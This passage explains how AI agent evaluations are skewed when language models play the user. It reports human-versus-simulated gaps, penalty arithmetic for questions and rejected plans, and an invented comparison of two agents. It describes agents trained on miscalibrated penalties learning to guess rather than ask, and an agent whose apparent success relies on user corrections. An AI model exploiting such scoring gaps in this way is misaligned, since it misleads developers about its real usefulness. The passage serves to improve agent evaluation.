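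Changing the language model that plays the user can also change an agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points on τ-bench's shop tasks in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The study compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones, and they were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

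In Zhou and colleagues' study, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. They also tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by describing their findings in its prompt. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, so better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic.

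Ask2Decide's human study found a difference between human and simulated users that affects training. Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and wrote 321 replies. They weren't experts in routing or scheduling, so they had notes with the missing facts and an automatic check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a language model playing the user with ordinary instructions.

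This matters for penalties because a correction after a rejected plan gives the agent a fact without a question. Suppose an agent lacks one fact, and any plan it makes without that fact will fail. It can ask first, or it can submit a plan and hope that the rejection includes the fact. If the rejection doesn't, it has to ask anyway. With a penalty of 0.10 for a question and 0.07 for a rejected plan, the average total penalties are:

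| User | Ask first | Submit a plan first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary simulated user, leaves out the fact 7% of the time | 0.10 | 0.07 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.077 |
| People, leave out the fact 43% of the time | 0.10 | 0.07 + 0.43 × 0.10 = 0.113 |

Training with the simulated user would teach the agent to submit a plan first, although asking first is better with people. More generally, if w is the chance that a rejection leaves out the fact, asking first is better as long as

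question penalty < rejection penalty / (1 − w)

The limit is 0.075 with the simulated user and 0.123 with people. A question penalty between those values would look well chosen in simulation but train the agent to guess when it should ask. If rejected plans carry no penalty, guessing is always penalized less than asking, so a developer who penalizes questions should also penalize rejected plans.

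This is a prediction from the reply rates, since Tang and colleagues didn't train any agents. In their sessions, the effect on final results was small. With people, 7.6% of plans were still impossible to carry out after revisions, compared with 6.1% with the ordinary simulated user. First plans were worse with the simulated user, with 48.5% impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% with people, so a developer can't assume that simulated users always make a task easier.

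Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, CalOp. A program first chooses how the user reacts to a plan (accepting, rejecting, hinting or correcting), at rates taken from nine of the participants. A language model then selects the relevant facts and writes a reply of suitable length. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Averaged over 11 measures, such as reply length and the number of facts given, its replies were about half as far from the human replies as the ordinary simulated user's were. That comparison includes replies from the people whose behaviour set the rates, so CalOp may be less accurate for new users. But the method is practical, because measuring such rates takes only a few dozen human sessions.

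### People reading transcripts

Some faults don't appear in any of these counts, so an agent with perfect precision and recall could still have them. *LHAW* (2026) includes three of them in its checklist for reviewing sessions: asking after the agent already needed the answer, asking three or more questions at the start without looking anything up, and asking in an order that forces the agent to backtrack.

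Readers should compare two sessions on the same task without knowing which agent produced them, as in RideWay. They should judge the burden on the user, and a program should still decide success where it can. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the sessions that failed τ-bench's check. Some of those checks may have been too strict, but a customer also can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly.

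A language model isn't a good replacement for these readers. GPT-5.1 rated the agent clearly higher than people did on how human it sounded and whether the rater would use it again. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulated result.

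### A report card for two invented agents

In an invented example, agents X and Y each handle the same 200 flight bookings. Each booking needs three facts that only the user knows, for a total of 600. X makes 480 requests, 300 of which obtain a needed fact. Y makes 500 requests, 450 of which do.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 70% | 70% |
| Messages with questions, per session | 1.0 | 2.0 |
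| Requests per session | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Requests per message | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| Question precision | 62.5% | 90% |
| Question recall | 50% | 75% |
| First proposed booking is right | 45% | 64% |
| Requests per successful session | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Requests per failed session | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Success with at most two requests | 61% | 67% |
| Success when the user often rejects a booking without saying why | 52% | 67% |
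| Readers found its session less tiring (40 pairs, 4 ties) | 14 | 22 |

X makes almost as many requests as Y but packs them into half as many messages. More than a third of X's requests obtain nothing useful, and it still misses half the facts it needs. If we score only success and messages, X looks like the better agent because it succeeds as often as Y and sends fewer messages.

X reaches a 70% success rate because the simulated user corrects its mistakes. Its first proposal is right only 45% of the time, and its success rate falls by 18 points when the user stops explaining rejections, while Y's falls by 3. X also makes only one request per failed session, compared with three per successful session, so it probably stops asking when a task gets difficult.

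Two of the rows are weaker evidence. With 200 sessions per agent, the six-point difference at equal request counts could be due to chance, and so could the readers' preference for Y in 22 of the 36 pairs that weren't ties. The differences in recall and in success with the less helpful user are much too large to be due to chance. If X was trained with a penalty per message, the developer should replace it with a penalty per request, add one for rejected bookings, and retrain X with a user who doesn't always explain what went wrong.
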